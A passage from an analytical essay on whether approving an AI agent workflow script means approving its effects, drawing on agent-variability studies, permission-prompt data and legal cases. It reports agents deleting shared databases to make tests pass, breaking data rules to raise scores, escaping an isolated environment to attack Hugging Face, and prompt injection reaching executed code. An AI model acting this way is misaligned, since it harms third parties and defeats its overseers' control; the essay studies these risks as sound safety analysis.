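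A perfect verifier would not have helped, because the agent never violated its permissions, which were too broad. A finer rule, such as a limit on taps per second, would probably have prevented the problem, and it would be just as static as the rule it replaced. In Shi and colleagues' analysis of the case, the agent taps every 50 milliseconds, and their proposed remedy relies partly on detecting intervals shorter than 100 milliseconds.

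Their other example is harder. An agent with permission to read email might use it to summarize meeting notes or to extract password reset links. The request to open a message can look the same in both cases, so a gate that checks only the request cannot distinguish them. Ray describes a similar difficulty with a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. A gate can check the recipient against a list, but deciding whether the message contains personal data takes judgment, and any judge will sometimes be wrong. This is a limit on permissions, but it is unrelated to the halting problem, because it would remain even if every program were certain to stop within a second.

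Theorem 1 is more relevant to someone who reads a script before approving it, because she is trying to predict from the text what will happen, as V is supposed to. It gives her a reason to want enforced prohibitions as well as reading the script herself. In run B, the permission rules allowed the repair agent's database command, so even V would have found no violation in the deletion. A rule against deleting anything from the shared database would have stopped the agent, even if nobody had foreseen the attempt.

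## What changes when the program calls an AI agent

The determination premise already fails for the program that deletes `.tmp` files, because its effects depend on what is in the folder. But anyone who reads that program knows that it can only delete files with that ending from a folder called `reports`. When a program calls a language model, whether a reader can work out a similar limit depends on what the program does with the model's answer.

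### Four uses of a model in a program

Some programs only store or display the model's answer. For example, a program might send a long report to a model, ask for a summary and save it as `summary.txt`. Someone reading the code doesn't know what the summary will contain, but she knows that the program will write one file and what it will be called. A bad summary can still mislead anyone who relies on it.

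A program may also use the agent's answer to pick one of several branches in its source. In a common version, which Anthropic calls "classify-and-act", one agent decides what type of task it has been given, and the script sends the task to a suitable agent or piece of code. If every branch is ordinary code, the reader can look up what each one does, even without knowing which one the model will pick.

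Some programs run the answer as a command or as code:

```javascript
const command = await askModel('Write a command that frees up disk space.')
execSync(command)
```

When a program passes a model's answer to `execSync`, a function that runs commands, the source code shows only that the computer will run whatever the model writes. That command might empty a cache or erase a disk. Text that the program inserts into the prompt can also influence the command. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) includes 21 test cases, in seven program files, where inserted text could pass through the model's answer into a function that runs text as code. A stranger who can get text into such a prompt may be able to choose what the computer runs.

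A program can also call an agent that has its own tools, such as a command line. The disk-space program could show its one command to a person before running it, but a program that calls an agent may receive only the agent's final answer, after the agent has run all its commands.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a static analysis that assumes a program can have any effect if it runs text as code. The analysis assumes the same of any separate program the first one starts, unless it can analyze that program too. An agent's choices have no source code to analyze, so the analysis would have to assume that the agent can have any effect.

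| Use of the model | What a reader of the source can know about the effects |
| :- | :- |
| Its answer is data to store or display | Where the text goes, but not what it says |
| Its answer picks a branch | What each branch does, but not which one the model picks |
| Its answer becomes a command or code | Only what the program's permissions rule out |
| It is an agent with tools | Only what the agent's permissions rule out |

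Dynamic workflows call models only through `agent()`, so they always involve the last of these uses. Even if a script needs only a one-word label, the subagent that picks it can open files and run commands first, unless someone has removed those tools.

### 3.5 billion outcomes, three kinds of effect

The following program sorts customers' messages into folders. Its `classify` function sends a message to a model that has no tools and returns the model's answer.

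```javascript
for (const message of messages) {
  const label = await classify(message)
  if (label === 'billing') move(message, 'billing')
  else if (label === 'bug') move(message, 'bugs')
  else move(message, 'general')
}
```

With 20 messages, there are 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 possible outcomes. Looking at one per second, a person would need about 110 years to see them all. But there are only three kinds of effect, one for each folder a message can go into, and a reader can find all three in the source. The worst outcome is that every message goes into the wrong folder. Because of the final `else`, this is true even if the model's reply doesn't name a folder.

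If one branch deleted the message instead of moving it, the reader could see that too. She would then have to decide whether she could accept any of the 20 messages being deleted, because the model might pick that branch for any of them.

The program that saves a summary has far more possible outcomes. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of 20 tokens. The program writes one text file whichever sequence the model produces.

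Now compare a program that consists of a single call:

```javascript
await agent('Tidy up the project folder.')
```

If the agent has a command line, it could delete files, install software or send the project to a stranger. Only its permissions limit what it can do. This program is shorter than the sorting program and has no branches, but someone who reads it learns much less about its effects.

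The number of paths a program can take is a poor guide to how much a reviewer can know. The number matters to a tester, who can try only some of the paths, but a reviewer who can see from the code that all 3.5 billion lead to the same three folders doesn't need to try any. The reviewer needs to know which kinds of effect are possible.

Everything an agent does on a command line is also, loosely speaking, of one kind, because it all involves running a command. But the comparison is useful only if a kind is narrow enough that someone who would accept one effect of that kind would also accept the others. Putting a message in the wrong folder is narrow enough, at least if the mistake is easy to fix, but running a command is too broad, because someone who would let an agent list the files in a folder might not want it to erase them.

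### What Claude Code holds fixed

When a workflow script is relaunched, it can repeat the same `agent()` calls without the agents repeating their work. The ban on clock and random calls in these scripts made the determination premise seem plausible because it keeps the `agent()` calls the same. According to Anthropic, when a user relaunches a stopped run, agents that had finished normally return their saved answers and don't run again. If an earlier answer has changed, the next agent may get a different prompt, and then it and every agent after it run afresh. An entirely new run has no saved answers. The script makes the same requests only if it gets the same answers, so if the first agent lists 41 files instead of 40, the script starts 41 rewriting agents.

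The developer can still use this skeleton to work out how many agents the script might start. Before the loop, it starts one agent to list the files, one for each file and one to run the tests, which makes 42 agents for 40 files. Each round of the loop adds a repair agent and a test agent. The script doesn't limit the number of rounds, but Claude Code has a documented limit of 1,000 agents, so there can be at most 479 rounds. The developer could therefore have known that as many as 479 agents might try to fix the cause, but not what any of them would do.

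Other things can change while the script stays the same. The developer's script doesn't name a model, so unless another setting assigns one, its agents use whichever model she has selected for the session. If an agent stops producing output for long enough, Claude Code restarts it with the same prompt but no record of the first attempt. The first attempt's changes to files remain, so the second may begin with a half-rewritten file.

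A script can also require an agent's answer to follow a set format, called a schema. For example, it could require the test agent to return a yes-or-no value and a list of failing tests. Claude Code checks the answer and makes the agent try again if it doesn't fit. After five failed attempts, the call fails. A schema would improve the developer's script, which currently starts a repair agent to find out why the tests fail whenever the test agent's answer isn't exactly `PASS`. If all the tests pass but the agent replies "PASS." with a full stop, the script still starts the repair agent.

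A model without tools produces only an answer, so a strict format can limit its effects to a few that a reader can check. An agent with tools acts before it gives its answer, so the format doesn't limit those actions. If the repair agent had to return `{ fixed: true }`, it could do so in both run A and run B.

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agent workflows in general, that the types of their inputs and outputs don't show what they may do. In one example, a subagent of OpenAI's Codex had the read-only job of reviewing a code change. It didn't change the project's files, but it generated an unrelated picture and saved it elsewhere on the computer. Someone who checked only the review and the project would not have noticed the picture.

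### The lines behind run B

Two lines of the developer's script did most to bring about run B:

```javascript
while (result !== 'PASS') {
  await agent(`Find out why these tests fail and fix the cause: ${result}`)
```

The repair prompt in the second line gives the agent a goal and leaves the method open. The prompt for the rewriting agents names a file and the change to make in it, but the repair prompt doesn't name a file or restrict the repair to code, so the agent could carry it out by changing the data. The repair prompt also includes `${result}`, the test agent's report, which didn't exist when the developer read the script. She therefore approved the prompt without seeing the part that the test agent would write.

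The first line sets only one condition for finishing, a report of `PASS`. Deleting the records made the tests pass, so the loop ended just as it did in run A.

However, the deletion was possible because of what the agents could access, not because of either line. All the agents had the same permission rules, so the agent that listed the files could also have found the password and deleted the records. It was much less likely to, because its task gave it no reason to change a database. A careful reader could have seen that the repair prompt was the riskiest line, but not that an agent could reach the customer records, because that depended on facts outside the script.

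Putting each repair agent in its own copy of the project, as Anthropic recommends for migrations, would not have helped. Separate copies keep agents from overwriting one another's edits, but a command sent from any copy would still reach the shared database.

### Is a prompt source code?

A prompt is part of the script's text, so the script's hash covers it and a reviewer can read it before the run. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), based on interviews with 20 developers, argues that some prompts function as programs. Developers write these prompts in advance, and the software later runs them on users' input. Changing a prompt can change what the software does as much as changing the code around it.

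The determination premise also requires rules for what each instruction does. A programming language has them, so a reader who knows the rules and the data can work out the result. English has no such rules. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) points out that natural language is ambiguous and depends on context, which makes it hard to analyze how a prompt will affect a model's output. The request to "fix the cause" leaves the agent to decide how, and it could do so by correcting two web addresses or by deleting customer records.

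A more detailed prompt would leave the agent less to decide. The developer could have added "change only files in `src/`", and the repair agent would probably have complied. But agents sometimes ignore such requests, as in the PocketOS case. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention another case, in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

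Many developers nevertheless rely on written requests. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 90% of the public software projects it studied had rules about the order of actions in their instruction files for coding agents. A typical rule is not to commit a change before running the tests. A reader can understand such a rule and still not know whether the agent will follow it.

No prompt can state everything its author wants, either. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements in three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but they did so inconsistently and were more likely to get worse at it when the model was updated. Putting every requirement into one prompt also lowered performance. The developer never wrote that agents should leave other teams' data alone. Agents would usually do so anyway, but a reader of her script can't tell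 in which runs they will.

### How much repeated runs differ

Researchers have measured how much agents' behavior varies when the request stays the same. In the largest of these experiments, reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs by coding agents, ten for each task and setup. Two runs of the same task usually began to differ within the first 1% of their text.

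In one example, two runs had the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and fixed the problem. Both ran at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness by always choosing the most probable token. Tiny rounding differences in the computers that run the model can still change which token is most probable.

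Early differences between tries can determine whether an agent succeeds. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try. Over five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time.

The number of steps an agent takes also varies. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 50 coding tasks with an unrestricted command line and ran each task five times. The standard deviation was between 18% and 69% of the average number of steps, depending on the model.

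The kinds of action an agent takes seem to vary less from run to run than the details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared 1,140 runs of office tasks such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools agents used scored 0.87, while the details they gave the tools, such as names and dates, scored 0.69. When requests were deliberately vague, the details scored only 0.52. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that agents mostly repeated the same types of action but not in the same order.

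These results are somewhat reassuring when each tool does one narrow thing, and in Yagubyan's study the varying details mostly did no harm. They are less reassuring for an agent with a command line, because the command itself is one of the details that can vary. If only tool names are compared, a command that lists files and a command that deletes customer records count as the same step.

For someone approving a script, how often an agent does something forbidden matters more than how much its runs vary in general. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times with the same prompt, data and budget. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the written rules about data, for example by training the program on a file meant only for evaluating it.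 Those 10 runs included the seven with the highest scores in the study. As in run B, doing something forbidden was an effective way to reach the stated goal.

Ten in 312 is about 3.2%, which might seem tolerable for one agent. If each of forty agents independently had that chance of breaking a rule, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − (302/312)^40 ≈ 73%.

This is only an illustration, since the rate depends heavily on the task and the agent. Two of the six combinations broke no rules in 52 runs, while another broke them in five. But rare behavior is much more likely to occur somewhere in a run if the script starts dozens of agents.

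Newer models may be steadier. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding agents that build web applications, Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, compared with about 0.025 for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent ones broke rules much less often, although whether they succeeded at a given task still varied from run to run. But *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that two runs can have almost the same success rate while succeeding at different tasks.

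### Could everything together settle the effects?

A defender of the determination premise could reply that a language model is also just a program. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a model's output is determined once we fix its internal numbers, its input, the random numbers it uses and the details of the computer's arithmetic. If we also fix the files and databases the agent works with, the whole run is determined. On this view, the developer's script is like the `.tmp` program.

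This is correct, but the comprehension premise would require her to know everything on that list. The user of the `.tmp` program can at least look in the folder before starting it. Nobody can work out from a model's internal numbers what it will do with a failing test. In practice, people find out by running the agent, and by then the records may be gone.

Variation between runs proves that the script alone doesn't determine its effects, but removing that variation wouldn't help the reader much. If the repair agent deleted the same records every time, a test on a copy of the database could have revealed the deletions, but the script would still contain nothing about customer records.

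### Services that nobody reviewed

Ordinary programs also call software that their reviewers have never seen. For example, an online shop sends each payment to an outside company whose code the shop's developers can't read. If a reviewer can still approve the shop's program, perhaps the developer can approve what her agents do.

The shop's reviewer relies on a description of what the service does, which is to charge a given card a given amount. Similarly, when tools that analyze programs can't read a piece of code, they use a summary of how data moves through it, according to *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). For a call to a language model, however, "no code describes what happens inside", and no such summary existed. The tools had to either ignore any connection between the model's input and output or assume that every input affected the output.

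Xu and colleagues built a tool that supplies the missing summaries. When set to miss about 1% of the real connections, it removed 44% to 66% of the false ones, depending on the model. But it works on calls that have already happened and shows which inputs shaped an answer, so a reviewer can't use it to predict what an agent will do.

The objection does show that the determination premise is too strict for much ordinary software. The payment company's code might have a bug that charges a customer twice, and the shop's source code would not reveal it. But the payment service and the repair agent differ in how much they can do. A reviewer can reasonably rely on a payment service because its documented effects are few. She would have less to rely on if the shop called a service that ran any command it received, even with no AI involved. But an agent whose only tool looks up an order's status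 is closer to the payment service than to the repair agent.

### Approving a plan for employees

Managers approve plans without knowing how their employees will carry out every step. Suppose the manager of a housing company approves a plan to replace the boilers in forty buildings. The plan requires workers to inspect each building afterwards, find the cause of any problem, and fix it. Nobody expects her to predict every repair, and her approval also covers replacing a faulty valve that the plan doesn't mention.

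The comparison works well for run A. The developer approved the forty rewrites and the correction of two web addresses in the same way, because they are ordinary parts of the job she described. But if a worker stopped a leak by shutting off the water to the building next door, hardly anyone would say the manager had approved it, even though the plan said to fix the cause. The description rule leads to the same conclusion.

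There are also reasons to trust a plan less when agents will carry it out. Longtime employees know many unwritten rules, and they can phone the manager when something looks odd. The repair agent started with a one-line prompt and a list of failing tests, and the developer could not give the script new input during the run.

Even where the comparison holds, it doesn't support the determination premise. A manager who approves a plan knows that it leaves many decisions to her employees. She can approve those decisions in advance only because she doesn't need to know what they will be. The argument about run B, however, requires that the developer knew the effects from reading the text.

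## Who answers for effects that nobody approved

When a worker stops a leak by shutting off the water next door, the neighbors complain to his company whether or not his manager approved the shutoff. Whether someone must answer for an effect is a separate question from whether she approved it. To answer for an effect is to owe something because of it, such as an explanation, a repair or money.

Approving something is different from having to answer for it. Dog owners answer for bites they never approved, and when a clerk approves an order for office chairs, her employer, not the clerk, owes the supplier. After an accident, "you approved it" often just means "this is yours to fix," so people easily confuse the two.

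The developer's approval, on the most plausible reading, did not cover the deletion in run B. But another team lost its data, and somebody should put that right.

### The case for holding her to everything

There is a good case that the developer should answer for whatever her script caused, even if she didn't approve it. The run started because she said yes when she could have refused, and nobody asked the other two teams. She also gains from the run, which rewrote forty files while she did something else, and it seems unfair to leave the harm with people who gained nothing from it. If she doesn't answer for the deletion, perhaps nobody will, because the repair agent has no money and cannot apologize in any way that matters.

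California has turned part of this argument into law. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend herself in court by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. People in the state were already liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. A defendant can still dispute that she caused the harm or could have foreseen it, so it might help a developer to argue that no careful person would have expected what the agent's code did.

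The case shows that someone should answer for run B, but not that she alone should. Whoever wrote the permission rules could have blocked database commands, and her company gains more from the run than she does. None of this shows that she approved the deletion.

### The DAO and the code that was the agreement

Some people hold that when everyone has agreed to be bound by a program, the code is the agreement, so they have agreed to whatever it allows. The DAO, an investment fund that existed as a program, tested this view in 2016. It ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments in a currency called ether. Investors paid ether for about 1.15 billion tokens, which let them vote on what to fund. The terms on the fund's website referred them to the code and stated that no other document could add to it or change it.

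The code had a mistake in the part that let investors take their money out. Simplified, it worked like this:

1. Look up how much ether the investor is owed.
2. Pay it out.
3. Record that the investor has been paid.

On Ethereum, an investor can be a program that responds to a payment by requesting the same money again. If it makes the request before step 3, the record still shows the full amount owing, so the fund pays a second and third time. On June 17, 2016, someone used this mistake to take about a third of the ether the fund had raised, according to LexBlog.

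An anonymous letter soon appeared, supposedly from whoever had done it, though nobody has authenticated it. The writer claimed that the code offered this feature to anyone who read it carefully, and therefore claimed lawful ownership of the ether under the terms.

The code kept the ether locked up for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* describes two proposals. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, suggested a "soft fork", an update that would stop the taker from using the ether but leave the payment history unchanged. Others wanted a "hard fork", which would move the ether back. In July, most of the network adopted a hard fork, and investors could exchange their tokens for ether. A minority refused and kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic, where the withdrawal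 still stands.

If the code was the agreement, every investor had approved losing the money, which is hard to believe. An investor who read step 2 would have taken it as permission for people to withdraw their own share. But the fork doesn't settle whether the code was the agreement, because no court ordered it and many of its supporters had money at stake. The minority also had a serious reason to refuse the fork, since a promise to treat code as final is worth little if a majority can undo results it dislikes.

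But that is a reason to hold people to their losses, and it doesn't show that they approved of them. A poker player agrees to pay what she loses, but that doesn't mean she approves of each losing hand.

The developer had agreed to even less. The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), notes in a guide to its model law on automated contracts that code often only carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere. Her script carried out a request to replace some network calls, and the other teams never agreed to let it determine what happened to their records.

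### Authority and ratification

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, including when they do more than the principal asked. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because the law generally treats software as a tool, but the rules are still useful for comparison. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often cite, sets out the main ones.

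A helper has *actual authority* to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to him, that she wants him to do it. Suppose a human contractor had done the repair in run B after the developer told him to find out why a test failed and fix the cause. He could reasonably believe that she wanted him to correct a web address, but hardly that she wanted him to delete customer records from a database that other teams used. Finding the password would not have changed that. Actual authority works much like the description rule because both depend on how a sensible person would understand the instruction.

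Under *apparent authority*, a principal may have to honor a deal that her agent had no actual authority to make. If a shop owner puts someone behind the till, customers can rely on the sales he makes there, even if the owner has privately told him not to sell anything. The rule protects outsiders who relied on appearances, so it doesn't obviously apply to run B, where no outsider made a deal with the repair agent.

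*Ratification* is approval after the fact. If a principal accepts what a helper did without authority, the law treats the act as authorized from the start. But her acceptance doesn't bind her if she was missing material facts and didn't realize it.

Suppose the developer sees the next morning that the tests pass, looks through the changed files and merges them. By the standard of ratification, she has accepted the forty rewrites but not the deletion, which she doesn't know about. If she finds out about it and keeps the result because she has a deadline, she has arguably ratified it, though not on behalf of the other teams.

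The exception protects only people who don't know they are missing something. Someone who says "ship it, I don't want to know what the agents did" knows she is missing something and has chosen to take the risk, so she may have ratified more than a colleague who checked every file.

### Thirteen trades that nobody saw

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what follows when programs make a deal that no person expected. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the standing offers there. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program, so it stopped placing new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. The existing offers ran low over the next six days.

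On April 19, the shortage caused the exchange's software to flag two customers as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then came from a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's program used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it found too few offers to calculate a price. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

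Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. In Singapore, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

The majority looked instead at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written almost all of its software. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his preset price, and whether he meant to profit from that. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running when there were no other offers, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which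 was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by canceling them.

The judges chose the programmer largely because the programs were deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output. B2C2's program could only follow the rules Boonen had written, so the judges could trace its trades back to him. At the original trial, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared such programs to a kitchen blender. The judge left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence that might be said to have a mind of its own.

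The deletion in run B traces back to a prompt that Claude wrote and a model's choice about how to follow it. No programmer had a rule about customer records. The majority would also consider what the person running the program knew, but the developer knew nothing about the deletion until it was over.

Another part of the reasoning depends less on determinism. The majority held that the contracts were valid even though nobody knew their terms beforehand, because both sides had chosen to trade through programs and had not reserved a right to check the results. People can make the same choice with an AI agent, although the majority spoke of programs acting within their programmed parameters. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes a scholar, L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to create a contract, and "Fix the cause" is a very vague instruction.

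One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. The answer seemed obvious, since Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown," and Mance would have let the trades be undone. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords." His test would be easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't require finding a programmer who had the outcome in mind.

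The majority bound two customers to a price they had never contemplated, without finding that they had approved it. The customers bore the risk because of how they had chosen to trade. The trial judge also listed seven errors and omissions without which Quoine would probably have escaped liability. For example, Quoine had no alert to warn that its program had stopped working, and no mechanism to block trades at abnormal prices.

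### Unexpected actions in the UNCITRAL model law

UNCITRAL adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. This one covers systems that act without human review, whether or not they are deterministic.

Article 7 attributes each action of such a system to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, it applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, which is close to the argument that the developer could have refused and stood to gain. The person need not have known what the system was doing, and surprise alone doesn't prevent attribution. But UNCITRAL stresses that attributing an action to someone doesn't settle whether they are liable or what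 they had in mind.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, softens this for unexpected actions. The other party to a contract can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the person behind the system could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it

Suppose the repair agent had decided that the tests failed because the database was too small, and had ordered a year's use of a larger one at the company's expense. The supplier would have received an ordinary order from a regular customer and had no reason to doubt it, so the company would probably have to pay. If the agent had ordered ten thousand databases, the supplier should have suspected an error, and the company could probably refuse to pay.

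It is less clear whether Article 8 would have helped Quoine's customers. They could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but it is debatable whether B2C2 should have known this while its program was trading unattended. The parties' agreement also overrides the article, and under Quoine's terms, completed trades were irreversible.

The model law would not apply to run B, because deleting records neither makes nor performs a contract. Courts are more likely to ask who should have foreseen that kind of harm.

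### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days in July, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet.

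The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. These claims do not depend on anyone at OpenAI having approved the attack.

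The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably." This can be consistent with the claim that the attack was foreseeable because, as in run B, what was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. A company can foresee some kind of attack without being able to predict this one. If the state is right, the models' unpredictability does not excuse the result and was a reason for OpenAI to take more care.

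The court has yet to rule on these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. The case may also do little to clarify liability for agents in general, because California is relying on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and much of the complaint is about whether OpenAI misled the public about safety.

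Even so, the state's theory could apply to run B on a smaller scale. After the PocketOS deletion, a company that leaves a database password where coding agents can find it should probably foresee that an agent may use it to do damage.

### A reviewer who did not choose the tool

A person may have to answer for an effect because she used the program, profited from it, accepted the rules of an exchange or should have taken more care. None of these grounds requires her to have approved the effect, so a ruling that the developer must pay for the lost records would not be evidence that she approved the deletion. Proving that she did not approve it would also not be enough to avoid paying.

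The case for holding her responsible for every effect is weaker if she is an employee whose company chose the tool. Suppose the company requires its developers to use Claude Code and an administrator wrote the permission rules. She could still have refused the run, but she would have had to explain the delay to her manager, and nothing in the script would have given her a good reason. The company also gets most of the benefit, and it can answer for the effects in her place.

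The factors in UNCITRAL's guide also point to the company, which deployed the system and controlled its settings. According to the guide, a person may use a system on someone else's behalf. In many countries, employers also have to pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, although the employee can sometimes still be sued.

She should still answer for her review. Her colleagues can fairly blame her if she scrolls past a plain instruction to delete the backups, or if she learns of the deletion in run B and keeps quiet. But it would be unfair to blame her for where the company kept its password or what the administrator allowed, unless she knew about this and said nothing.

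She can make this division clearer by recording what she based her approval on, for instance "I read the script, but I haven't checked what the agents can reach." The company would then know, before the run, that nobody had yet checked whether the agents could get into the customer database. The note would not undo any damage, and it might not protect her in court.

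## Approving each action while the program runs

When the developer approved her script, no agent had yet chosen to delete anything, so there was no deletion for her to consider. Claude Code can also ask about a single action just before an agent takes it. It didn't ask about the deletion in run B because the permission rules allowed database commands. Suppose an administrator had removed that rule. In manual mode, the repair agent would have had to wait while the developer looked at a command like this one:

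```bash
psql "$SHARED_DB" -c "DELETE FROM customers WHERE country_code IS NULL"
```

`psql` is a program that sends commands to a database. If she says no, the records are safe, even though nobody predicted the command. If she says yes, she has approved the deletion under the description rule, because she had a plain description of it. She also has far less to understand than when she approves a script that starts forty agents.

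### What a single command leaves out

The prompt doesn't show how many records lack a country code, that two other teams use those records, or what the agent has tried so far.

Some commands also have effects that their text doesn't show. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They give the example of an agent running `cargo build`, the usual command for building a Rust program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the build can read the user's login keys and change her settings, but the approval prompt shows only a routine build command.

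Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects instead. Their system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes to files until the user accepts them, so she can approve the actual changes rather than guess them from a command. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. But YoloFS covers only files, so it would not have held back a deletion in a shared database.

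Most commercial products give the user less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of their approval prompts show a raw command on one line. Users get more information when they approve a whole plan or a file edit, which often comes with a preview of the change.

Asking about every action is also slow. If each of the forty rewriting agents needs permission for three commands, the developer, who is probably doing other work by then, gets 120 prompts, and each agent waits until she answers. To avoid this, Anthropic suggests adding the tools that agents need to the permission rules before a long run. A developer who follows this advice could easily write a rule like the one in run B.

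### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users approve by reflex.

Even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all prompts, because most are about harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The steps users take to avoid prompts are better evidence. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed every Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which has almost no prompts.

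*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A tool that stops asking after ten approvals in a row might therefore be responding to the user's tiredness.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. So even if the developer studies her script line by line, we can't assume she will study the prompts that follow.

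Developers who knew about accidents weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. These results are self-reported, come from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and don't show causation.

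### A test with 1,053 people

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

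The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
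| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. People did worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, refusing about 15% of the commands it blocked and 5% of those it allowed.

Testers also missed more dangerous commands as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although hasty testers may also have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. The developer would answer more than half of her 120 prompts in the range where testers did worst.

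These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command and didn't know the project well. Nobody had asked them to look out for danger, and asking makes a large difference in code review. A developer who sees a command aimed at her own customer database would probably do better than 13.6%.

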